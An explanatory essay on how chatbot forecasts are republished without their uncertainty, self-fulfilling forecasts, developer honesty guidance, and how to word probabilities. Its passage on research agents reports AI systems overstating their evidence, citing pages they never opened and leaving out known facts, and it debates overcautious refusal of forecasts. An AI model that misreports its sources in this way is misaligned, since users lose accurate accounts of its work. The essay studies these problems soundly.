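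To test their claim that probability forecasts discourage voting, researchers had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game for money. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Moving the forecast odds of winning from even to 70–30 reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving them to 90–10 reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

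A game in which players pay to vote and get the payoff at once is not much like a real election, where many people vote out of duty or habit. In the survey experiment, about 93% said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Oleg Urminsky, who studied the same question with Lucy Shen, reported in a reply to Gelman that they found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. That is too few people to rule out a small effect, and Westwood and colleagues answer that saying you will vote takes no effort.

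A headline that names a winner without a probability might have a stronger effect than one that gives a 70% chance, because it leaves less doubt. It might also have a weaker effect if readers don't take chatbots seriously.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read chatbots' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A republished forecast usually comes with several paragraphs of reasons, which may make readers more confident in it too. But the study's questions had known answers, and people may be more sceptical of claims about the future.

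*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who made forecasts for a living relied on it less, and their accuracy suffered. But *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that after watching an algorithm make mistakes, people often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better.

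Neither experiment used a chatbot, but together the results suggest that people may trust an algorithm until they see it fail. A site that publishes new forecasts every week and never revisits the old ones keeps readers from seeing the failures, whereas OutKick's running score against ChatGPT shows them.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Forecasts of elections and prices can be self-affecting because the people who read them can also affect the result. Publishing Copilot's forecast that Spain had a 16% chance of winning the World Cup could not help Spain win.

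Two papers from 1954 address whether a forecast can be correct when publishing it affects the outcome. Herbert Simon considered elections, in which some voters join the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) and some rally to the expected loser (an underdog effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered prices. If farmers read that the price of wheat will be high, they may plant more, which pushes the price down. All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

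Let g(p) be the true chance of a yes-or-no event after someone publishes the probability p. The published forecast is correct if g(p) = p. g(p) can't be below p when p is 0, or above p when p is 1. So if g has no jumps, g(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Suppose that publishing p makes the true chance

g(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the true chance of an event 0.3 + 0.4p. This is a bandwagon effect, since a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If a forecaster publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 58%, so the forecast is 12 points too high. Correcting the forecast to 58% changes the true chance to 53.2%, and publishing 53.2% changes it to 51.3%. Further corrections approach 50%. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.4p confirms that 50% is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces.

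The chance before anyone published is a separate question. It might have been 58% or 45%, and a forecaster who reported it accurately would still turn out to be wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which considers models whose predictions change the data later used to test and retrain them. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining produces a stable model if people's reactions to the model are weak enough. In the example above, each correction is 0.4 times as large as the previous one, so the process converges.

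A self-consistent forecast isn't always the one with the best score. With the formula above, publishing 50% gives an average Brier score of 0.25, and no other forecast does better. But suppose the bandwagon effect is twice as strong:

g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only self-consistent forecast is still 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, the event happens 90% of the time and the average score is 0.10. Publishing 0% does equally well. The only honest forecast therefore has the worst score, and a forecaster can get a better one by exaggerating, because readers then help make the forecast come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a forecaster can be calibrated on the outcomes that the forecasts help produce and still have the worst possible average score.

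For some events, any of several forecasts could come true if people believed it. If savers believe a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if they believe it is safe, it may survive. The forecaster therefore partly chooses the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish.

Point forecasts can have the opposite problem. Imagine an election between A and B with a strong underdog effect, so that A has a 40% chance of winning after the headline "AI predicts A will win" and a 60% chance after "AI predicts B will win". Whichever candidate the headline names will probably lose. Switching the name makes readers' reactions jump, but a published probability can change gradually, so a self-consistent forecast may exist near 50%.

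### Has a published forecast moved anything?

Nobody seems to have shown that a chatbot's forecast has moved a market, a vote or betting odds. The best precedent comes from an ordinary statistical model. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, partial vote counts skewed FiveThirtyEight's live forecast, which briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, though they lost it. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a prediction market, then also rose above 50%. US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

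Financial experts thought the bond movement was a reaction to the forecast, because little else was happening at the time. But traders could see the same partial counts that had misled FiveThirtyEight, and some may have made the same mistake on their own. This is also a single case, and traders were watching FiveThirtyEight minute by minute. Few traders are likely to watch a news site that closely for ChatGPT's predictions about bitcoin.

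The 11 predictions of a rise published in September did not keep Bitcoin from falling by early December. They may still have affected the price, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. An effect would be easier to detect in a small cryptocurrency, where a few thousand dollars of buying can move the price. A researcher could publish forecasts for randomly chosen tokens and compare their prices with those of the tokens not chosen, but the experiment would put investors' money at risk.

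In an election, the size of a forecast's effect on turnout matters less than whom it affects. A forecast that discourages both sides equally doesn't change the winner. If A's supporters outnumber B's by 51 to 49, B wins only if turnout among A's supporters falls about 4% further than among B's. In the election game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the favoured team reacted differently from players on the other team. Their suggestion that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends largely on Democrats having seen more forecasts. Chatbot forecasts would need a similarly uneven audience to change a result in this way, and no one appears to have measured who reads them.

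### When chatbots find earlier forecasts

An assistant that searches for "bitcoin price end of 2026" can find articles about what other chatbots predicted. It may then use those predictions in its answer, which a news site may publish as a new forecast. How often this happens is unknown, but search makes it easy, and the articles' headlines closely match users' questions.

Assistants can also make the problem worse by overstating what their sources show and citing pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that seven AI systems had written from web pages and papers, using language models to compare each report's main conclusions with the evidence in the documents it cited. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger than that evidence allowed, as were about half of Claude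 Opus 5.5's and about nine in ten of Gemini Deep Research's. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An assistant that reads only the headline and a short extract in the search results will miss a hedge lower down the page.

Sometimes a model has the right information but leaves it out. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave GPT-6 Astra 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, it correctly identified 98% as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. An assistant might likewise recognise, when asked, that a price target came from another chatbot, but otherwise not mention this to the user. Zyskind raised the 8% to 95% by building the answer from the model's separate judgments, so developers can at least reduce the problem.

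A simple model shows how the loop could magnify a small distortion. Suppose the independent evidence supports a probability e. Each new chatbot gives a weight w to the last published forecast and the remaining weight to the evidence, and each publication makes the forecast sound d percentage points more certain than it was. The chatbots' forecasts then settle at

e + d × w / (1 − w).

If the evidence supports 60%, publication adds 5 points to each forecast, and each new forecast gives the last published figure a weight of one half and the evidence the rest, the forecasts settle at 65%. With a weight of 0.8 on the published figure, they settle at 80%, although no single retelling added more than 5 points and no new evidence appeared. If publication adds nothing, the forecasts return to 60% for any weight below 1.

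These weights are invented, but they show why an assistant should look for the origin of a figure. If a chatbot's bitcoin forecast came from the options market, for example, the assistant can get today's figure from that market.

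## Whether an assistant should answer

If publishers often cut the hedge from a chatbot's forecast, assistants could most simply avoid the problem by not forecasting. An assistant could also report polls, market prices and expert opinion without adding its own view. Or it could state its own probability and accept that some readers will see only part of the answer.

### Refusing

The case for refusal rests on three premises: readers won't see the caveats, the forecast may add nothing to odds that anyone can look up, and the many people who use the same model will adopt its mistakes.

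Caveats often get lost when a forecast is published, and an assistant's forecast often only repeats the odds, but neither is a reason to refuse. The assistant can put the uncertainty into the forecast itself. A forecast that repeats the odds still helps a user who didn't know them, as long as the assistant names the source.

The third premise is more serious. Suppose a million people each estimate a candidate's chance of winning, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of their estimates will be off by about 0.02 points. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot, whose answer is 10 points too high, and each moves halfway towards it. About three quarters of them end up closer to the truth, and the typical error falls from 20 points to 11. But the average is now 5 points too high, and adding more people won't correct it. Polls of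 experts and prediction markets depend on the crowd's estimate, so they can become less accurate even when most individuals become more accurate.

Real people already share errors because they read the same news, so the loss would be smaller in practice. The worry still appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It says that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and it asks Claude to avoid "a homogenization of views".

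One assistant's refusal doesn't stop the article, because a writer on a deadline can ask another chatbot, probably a less careful one. Claude at first declined to predict the date of an attack on Iran, but Grok's date became the story anyway. A defender of refusal can reply that "someone else will do it" would excuse almost anything. Askell and colleagues count it as only one consideration among several, including how severe the harm is and whether the model causes it directly. Refusing to give a football tip achieves very little because the harm is so small, but when a forecast could start a panic, the availability of other chatbots is a much weaker reason to answer.

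An assistant that refuses should also give a reason that stays true however often the user asks, such as that no single day is likely. If it insists that nobody can know the date and then names a weekend when asked again, as Claude did, a reader may reasonably conclude that it had been hiding something.

A refusal can itself reveal information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, addresses this for confidential instructions. If a user asks whether the instructions contain a certain word, the model should refuse whether or not they do, so that the refusal reveals nothing. Some forecasts raise the same problem. If an assistant tells users that nine banks are very unlikely to fail this year but declines to discuss a tenth, it could start a run on the tenth. The assistant would do better to treat all ten alike, either by declining to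 forecast the failure of any named bank or by giving the same general failure rate for each. Refusal is most defensible in cases like this, where a forecast can cause the harm it predicts.

Elsewhere, both developers treat evasion as a fault. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "itself a form of agenda". Askell and colleagues use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and they write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. They also allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself, so openly refusing and giving a reason is not cowardice. But "nobody knows what bitcoin will do" is an evasion if the assistant could have given a range.

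### Reporting other people's forecasts

An assistant that only reports existing forecasts can tell a user that Opta gives Spain a 16% chance and that bookmakers give about the same. The case for this policy is that such sources are usually at least as accurate as a chatbot, and that readers can trace them. A pollster or betting market has a known method and track record, and the assistant adds no authority of its own to the figure. The World Cup study and ForecastBench suggest that this policy is hard to improve on for a football match or a Senate race.

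The policy fails where nobody has published a forecast, because an assistant that followed it strictly would have nothing to offer on the questions where AI forecasts are most useful. Somebody would still have to choose a base rate, even if a defender of the policy argued that base rates are public facts too and that an assistant can always report one. A forecast for a midterm election could start from all midterms, only those with an unpopular president, or only those since the parties became as polarised as they are now. Each gives a different figure, so picking one requires a judgement about the coming election.

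Reporting existing forecasts involves similar choices, even when there are many sources. If one market gives a candidate a 55% chance, another 62% and a polling model 70%, an assistant that quotes only one is choosing among them, and if it averages them it is making its own forecast. A few thousand dollars can also move the price in a thinly traded market, so somebody who wanted the headline "AI gives our candidate 60%" could buy contracts before asking the chatbot. The assistant can avoid most of these problems by quoting several sources, with their dates, and ignoring markets with little trading.

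The policy can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the market gives a candidate 60%, the assistant's own estimate is 70%, and the user asks what it thinks. If it answers only "60%", the user will take that for the assistant's own view. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding is a lie of omission. Askell and colleagues are more permissive, giving the assistant a weak duty to volunteer information and a much stronger one not to deceive. Under their approach, an assistant could say that it prefers to quote the market and not give its own estimate, but it couldn't present the market's figure as its own.

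### Giving its own probability

This policy assumes that the assistant is reasonably calibrated and that its estimate contains information the public sources lack. Ordinary chatbots' estimates often don't, because much of their apparent skill comes from the odds they read.

There is an exact condition for when an extra estimate is worth having. Let σ_m be the typical size of the market's error, σ_a the typical size of the assistant's, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If neither is biased, the most accurate weighted average of the two forecasts gives the assistant's estimate a weight of

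w = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_a) / (σ_m² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_mσ_a).

This is above zero only if ρ is smaller than σ_m/σ_a. Suppose the assistant's errors are typically 25% larger than the market's, so that σ_m/σ_a is 0.8. If the errors correlate at 0.9, which is plausible for an assistant that has just read the odds, its own estimate adds nothing and it should quote the market. If they correlate at 0.5, its estimate should get a weight of about 0.29. With the market at 60% and the assistant at 70%, the best forecast is then about 63%, and its error variance is 11% lower than the market's, even though the assistant alone is less accurate than the market.

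The correlation is hard to measure because nobody observes the true odds in a single election. But the condition suggests that an assistant should depart from a good market price only when it can point to something the price probably doesn't reflect, and then only slightly.

A harder problem for this policy is that readers treat the number as authoritative. "ChatGPT gives the Democrats 63%" looks like a measurement, but the same question in a new conversation might produce 58%. ChatGPT's models also change too often for it to have a long record as a single forecaster. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT removed GPT-5 in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and added GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A reader who finds an early-2026 forecast of year-end prices in December may be unable to question the model that made it, and the current model's record may not show how accurate the old one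 was.

The best argument for answering is that most of the alternatives are worse. Newspapers print pundits' predictions without probabilities or track records, whereas a developer can test a model on thousands of questions before releasing it. A stated probability can also be scored later, unlike a remark such as "Spain look strong". This argument holds only if the published version includes the probability and someone has tested the model.

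An assistant can choose the policy that suits each question. If there is an active market or a good set of polls, it should quote them with a date, and add its own view if the user wants it or if it has a specific reason to disagree. If there is nothing to quote, it should give its own probability and say that the estimate is its own.

Sometimes an assistant has almost no evidence for a prediction. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 text, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved answer is that the assistant can't predict how she will respond, and the disapproved one is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." Declining to predict accurately reflects what the assistant knows in this case, but it would be false modesty if the user asked about the World Cup, because a few minutes of searching would turn up good odds.

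### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Neither company's guidance on honesty contains a rule for forecasts that will be published, but several of the general rules apply.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be calibrated, which they define as conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. A calibrated assistant would not give a "definitive closing price" for bitcoin, or claim to have no idea when it could give a range. They also forbid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. "Spain is the most likely winner" was true in June, but without its 16% chance, a user could think Spain would probably win.

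OpenAI's 2025 text lists "predictions of future states" among the reasons for uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever that would or should influence what the user does, and take more care when the stakes are high. It should use ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

That default suits forecasts badly, though it makes sense for the population of Paraguay. "It might be Spain" could mean a 16% chance or a 45% one, and an editor can delete "it might be" without noticing that the uncertainty is lost. OpenAI classes the default as a guideline, which context can override, so an assistant could reasonably treat a request for a forecast as a request for a probability. The advice on uncertain quantities is more useful. When asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, the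 model may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" counts as a violation. By that standard, a bitcoin forecast of $105,480 is far too precise.

OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is difficult to apply to forecasts. Suppose these outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the assistant's pick has a chance p of being right. A confident answer then scores 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1, so the confident answer scores higher whenever p is above 50%. An assistant that maximised this score would present a 51% favourite as a certainty. If a confident mistake loses 6 points instead of 2, hedging is best between 50% and 83%. Under both scoring systems, the assistant should give no answer below 50%, which would rule out naming any favourite for the World Cup, because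 no team's chance of winning is that high.

OpenAI can't have intended that, and it adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. The ranking works for questions such as what a country's capital is, where an answer is already right or wrong when the assistant gives it. In a forecast, the assistant needs to get the probability right, so the Brier score is a better guide.

OpenAI has two rules about pressure from users that seem to conflict. For objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a forced-choice prompt can change a forecast's format but not its underlying probability. But when a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model in the approved reply playfully flips "an imaginary coin" and lands on yes. That example comes from guidance on contested opinions, where there may be no fact to report.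 If the model answered a question about an election this way, a news site could publish the coin toss as ChatGPT's prediction.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to the release notes, the version of 18 August 2026 clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to forecasts. For example, "Who won the election?" has a false premise if nobody has voted yet. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October, announced a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model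 can also take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

The October version dropped most of the detailed style guidance, possibly including the default against percentages. Overall, the change seems modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. These documents describe aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them.

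### Elections and investments

Some developers have set stricter limits for elections. In 2024, Google had its Gemini app refuse election questions and refer users to Google Search, and OpenAI's ChatGPT began telling users that it had no information about the result of the British election. A blanket rule like Google's is easy to apply consistently, so users can't infer anything about a particular race from a refusal. But it blocks questions with settled answers. By October 2026, all ten of Wheeler's chatbots would name winners.

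One of OpenAI's firmest commitments also concerns elections. In its 2025 text, the company says it will not allow people to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", and Mowshowitz found such principles unchanged in October. An honest forecast that happens to discourage a few voters surely doesn't violate this commitment. A campaign would clearly violate it by asking for an invented forecast to persuade the other side's supporters that their race was lost. The assistant may be unable to tell the two requests apart by their wording, but it can give both the same honest probability, which is of little use to the campaign.

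Financial regulators have mostly addressed investors rather than assistants. In January 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, warned the public that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes. The same month, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and two other bodies told investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information to predict the market's direction or a security's price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a similar warning about AI tools in March 2025. The CFTC's warning is too strong if it means that AI forecasts have no skill, but it is good advice about exact prices months ahead.

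Rules supplementing the EU's Market Abuse Regulation require people who produce investment recommendations to label forecasts and price targets as such, state the main assumptions behind them and give the date and time. Articles that publish a chatbot's price target would be much more informative if they met that standard. Many don't have to, because bitcoin is not a financial instrument under those rules and journalists have some exemptions. The US Supreme Court decided in 1985 that publishers of genuine, impersonal investment advice need not register as investment advisers. So the law often leaves the quality of a republished price forecast to the outlet and the assistant.

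### When readers don't know about the role

Bitcoin.com News told the chatbots to answer as an analyst. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true, from performative ones, which both speakers know don't directly express Claude's views. Honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so if the analyst's price target was performative, the assistant didn't lie to the writer.

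They also say that if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain its meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. An assistant could explain in the same way what a chart pattern means to traders who believe in such patterns. But part of the justification is that the user can always ask Claude what it really thinks of tarot. Someone who reads "ChatGPT predicts $105,480" can't ask, and doesn't know that ChatGPT was playing a role.

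Many people begin prompts with "as a seasoned analyst" because they believe it produces better answers, not because they want a performance. A performative answer is honest only when both sides understand that it is one. If the writer would be surprised to learn that the assistant didn't believe the number it gave, they don't share that understanding. The assistant should then treat the role as a request for an analyst's style and vocabulary, and keep its own probabilities. It can give a range and stay in the role, since real analysts give ranges too.

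If the writer does understand, though, the two companies treat the readers differently. Askell and colleagues apply the honesty rules to Claude's own assertions and to the people it is interacting with, so they would treat misled readers mainly as a question of harm. They also consider it worse to cause harm directly than to enable harm that someone else freely chooses to cause, which places much of the blame on a writer who hides the assistant's role. OpenAI's 2025 text includes third parties in the honesty rule itself, so by default the model should not mislead them. But users can override that rule with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI leaves some of the responsibility to its usage policies, which may forbid using a model's output to mislead others.

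One of OpenAI's examples suggests when an assistant might acceptably invent a figure. A user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate. OpenAI explains that the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Readers of satire shouldn't expect truth either, but readers of a news article about bitcoin reasonably do, so the example doesn't justify inventing a price target for them.

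A writer and an assistant may both understand that a prediction isn't sincere, but the easier it is to foresee that readers will think it is, the less that understanding excuses the assistant. An assistant can't be responsible for every way people might quote it, which is a good reason not to restrict fiction. Novelists need characters who make confident predictions, and any line of dialogue can be copied without its context. But a request for a "definitive closing price" in two or three sentences has no plot or characters, and it is hard to think of a use for the answer other than quoting it.

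### How much likely publication should count

The assistant usually has to guess whether a forecast is for publication. OpenAI notes that when a developer has built a model into another product, the model can't determine how its output relates to what the end user sees. An ordinary chat may contain clues, such as a strict length limit, a request for something quotable or a mention of other chatbots' answers. The assistant could ask, but most users would find the question tiresome, and a writer can answer falsely.

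Even a small chance of publication can matter, because readers may greatly outnumber users. Suppose 1,000 people ask for bitcoin's year-end price and ten of them publish the answer, each to 20,000 readers. Only 1% of the conversations lead to an article, but those articles reach 200 times as many people as asked. The assistant can't tell which ten users will publish its answer, so it is choosing one way to answer all 1,000.

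How much weight those readers deserve depends on what the precaution costs everyone else. If q is the chance of publication, B the benefit of a precaution to readers and C its cost to the user, the precaution is worthwhile when

q × B > C.

Including a probability does a private user almost no harm and often helps them, so it is justified even if q is tiny. A refusal deprives the 990 who only wanted to know of the whole answer, while the ten writers can go to another chatbot. That makes C large and B small, so refusing may not be justified even when publication is nearly certain. When publication is likely, an assistant should therefore usually still answer, but answer differently.

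OpenAI already asks its models to consider who will read a text, though for reasons of privacy. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the October version of the Model Spec in which a user tells the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. An assistant that can consider readers in this way can also consider whether strangers will understand a prediction of "$105,480" given without explanation.

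Publication makes a harm broader, but the other factors that Askell and colleagues list vary a great deal between forecasts. They include how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the information is freely available anyway. Applied to the kinds of forecast that news sites publish, they suggest different defaults:

| Forecast | Main harm if readers trust it too much | Could publication change the result? | Reasonable default |
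|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup winner | Lost bets | No | Quote the odds |
| Senate race | Voters think the result is settled | Perhaps slightly | Quote polls and markets, with the chance of an upset |
| Bitcoin's year-end price | Lost savings | Probably very little | Give a range with a probability |
| Price of a tiny cryptocurrency | Lost savings | Yes | Explain the risks and give no price target |
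| Failure of a named bank | A run on the bank | Yes | Treat every bank alike |

The case for withholding a prediction because it is likely to be published is clearest when the request is for the future price of a tiny cryptocurrency. The price is easy to move, there may be no independent forecast to quote, and the person asking may own the coins and want a headline that helps to sell them. The assistant can instead explain how easily such prices collapse, which gives an honest user most of what they need.

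## How to word a forecast that may be quoted

When an assistant does answer, it can't control which sentence a writer copies, so the sentence that contains the forecast has to include its uncertainty too. If the writer copies only "Spain will win", readers won't see the caveats around it.

### A sentence that can stand alone

One way to check a forecast is to delete everything that isn't grammatically necessary. "I'm not certain, but Spain will win" and "Spain will win, though there is still enormous uncertainty" both become "Spain will win". "Spain has a 16% chance of winning" becomes "Spain has a chance of winning", which is vague but true. Because the probability is in the main clause, a writer who wants a flat prediction has to write a new sentence rather than trim the original.

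An assistant could have used the figures Copilot cited in June to write, "In mid-June 2026, Opta's simulations gave Spain a 16% chance of winning the men's World Cup." This wording includes the outcome, the probability, the source and the date.

A forecast should define its outcome precisely enough that two people with opposite hopes would agree on whether it happened. "Spain beats Argentina" leaves open whether extra time counts, and Spain won the final in extra time after a draw at 90 minutes. Bitcoin trades around the clock, so "the year-end price" needs a time zone and an exchange. A forecast of a strike "on Iran" should specify whether an attack on an Iranian ship counts.

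If the forecast is a range, it needs a stated chance of containing the result. When the favourite has less than an even chance, it also helps to give the chance that it won't win, such as "an 84% chance that another team wins".

If a forecast names its source, such as a market, a set of polls, a base rate or the assistant's own judgement, readers can see how much it adds to what they already know. Making Opta the subject of the sentence also makes it harder to credit the figure to "AI models", as NDTV's summary did. A date such as "15 June 2026" is clearer than "currently", which will seem to refer to a different time if the forecast is quoted in December.

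### What readers take "likely" to mean

People disagree widely about what odds words like "likely" express, so an assistant that uses one instead of a percentage to save space risks being misunderstood. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had unanimously approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

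Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, and other organisations have since published their own scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO. The scales differ even on "likely":

| Scale | Meaning of "likely" |
|---|---|
| Kent | about 63–87% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% |
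| NATO | 60–90% |
| US intelligence (current) | 55–80% |

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that people use it. According to *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey of NATO officers found that they knew Kent's scale but didn't follow it. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

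*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries. Readers took words such as "likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In another study by the same group, the average reader put "likely" at 54% and "unlikely" at 44%, only ten points apart. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used sentences from American intelligence reports, and its readers put the two words at 73% and 29%. So an assistant can't prevent misreading by learning what "likely" means to the average person, because the average depends on the subject.

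Wintle and colleagues also tested ways of giving readers the official numbers. They asked 924 people what range of probabilities the authors meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range:

| What readers saw | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word, with a link to the scale | 39% |
| The word, with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| The word, with the range in brackets after it | 66% |

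Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the pop-up used it, even though the instructions mentioned the pop-up, so newspaper readers are unlikely to look up a chatbot's original answer. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) likewise advised the IPCC to put a numerical range beside every probability word. For a forecast that may be quoted, though, brackets are a poor place for the number because an editor can easily remove them. Putting "a 70% chance" in the main clause should work at least as well for readers, though these experiments didn't test it.

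### What models mean by the same words

Even a reader who knows what people usually mean by "likely" has to guess what a model means by it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers, averaging 51% for "possible" compared with 37% for people. So when a model calls an event "unlikely", readers will tend to think the event is less probable than the model meant.

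The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the starting number, Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. Even the best model loses some information when it converts a probability into a word, and the reader's interpretation adds more error.

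Models also use a phrase differently from one subject to another. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated a model's confidence in a claim by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, that average differed from the model's confidence by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other tasks. Even if a user has learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" about medicine, the word may reflect a different level of confidence when the subject is politics.

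A model given the right number can still describe it with the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by having them choose phrases from fixed lists to describe simulated predictions. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain an estimate was than how likely an event was, and giving them summary figures didn't correct the errors. Most of the nine models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

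Phrases such as "very likely" do contain some information about whether a model's answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, scored two models' phrases by what people usually mean by them. In seven of eight tests, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But an assistant that has a probability should state it as a number.

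### Whether a range costs trust

People who publish estimates often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some readers saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and some read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement.

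Across four such experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the numbers and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced them. Vague statements lowered both kinds of trust more. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. A later experiment used different versions of a live BBC News article. The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% about as much when the article added "between 3.7% and 4.1%".

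These figures described the present, and people may judge forecasts differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) therefore included projections of future COVID-19 deaths, and again found that a range had little effect on trust while a bare statement of uncertainty could reduce it. The paper also cites a study in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Giving a range may therefore reduce trust slightly, and for a bitcoin forecast that reduction would be justified.

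In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range reduced trust less when it came with a central figure. In another, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. So it helps to give today's price along with a bitcoin range, since readers can then see how far the price might fall.

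### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots often hedge in the first person. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 Americans answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. When half of its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", people agreed with it 75% of the time instead of 81%, and their own accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. They were also less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could have been due to chance.

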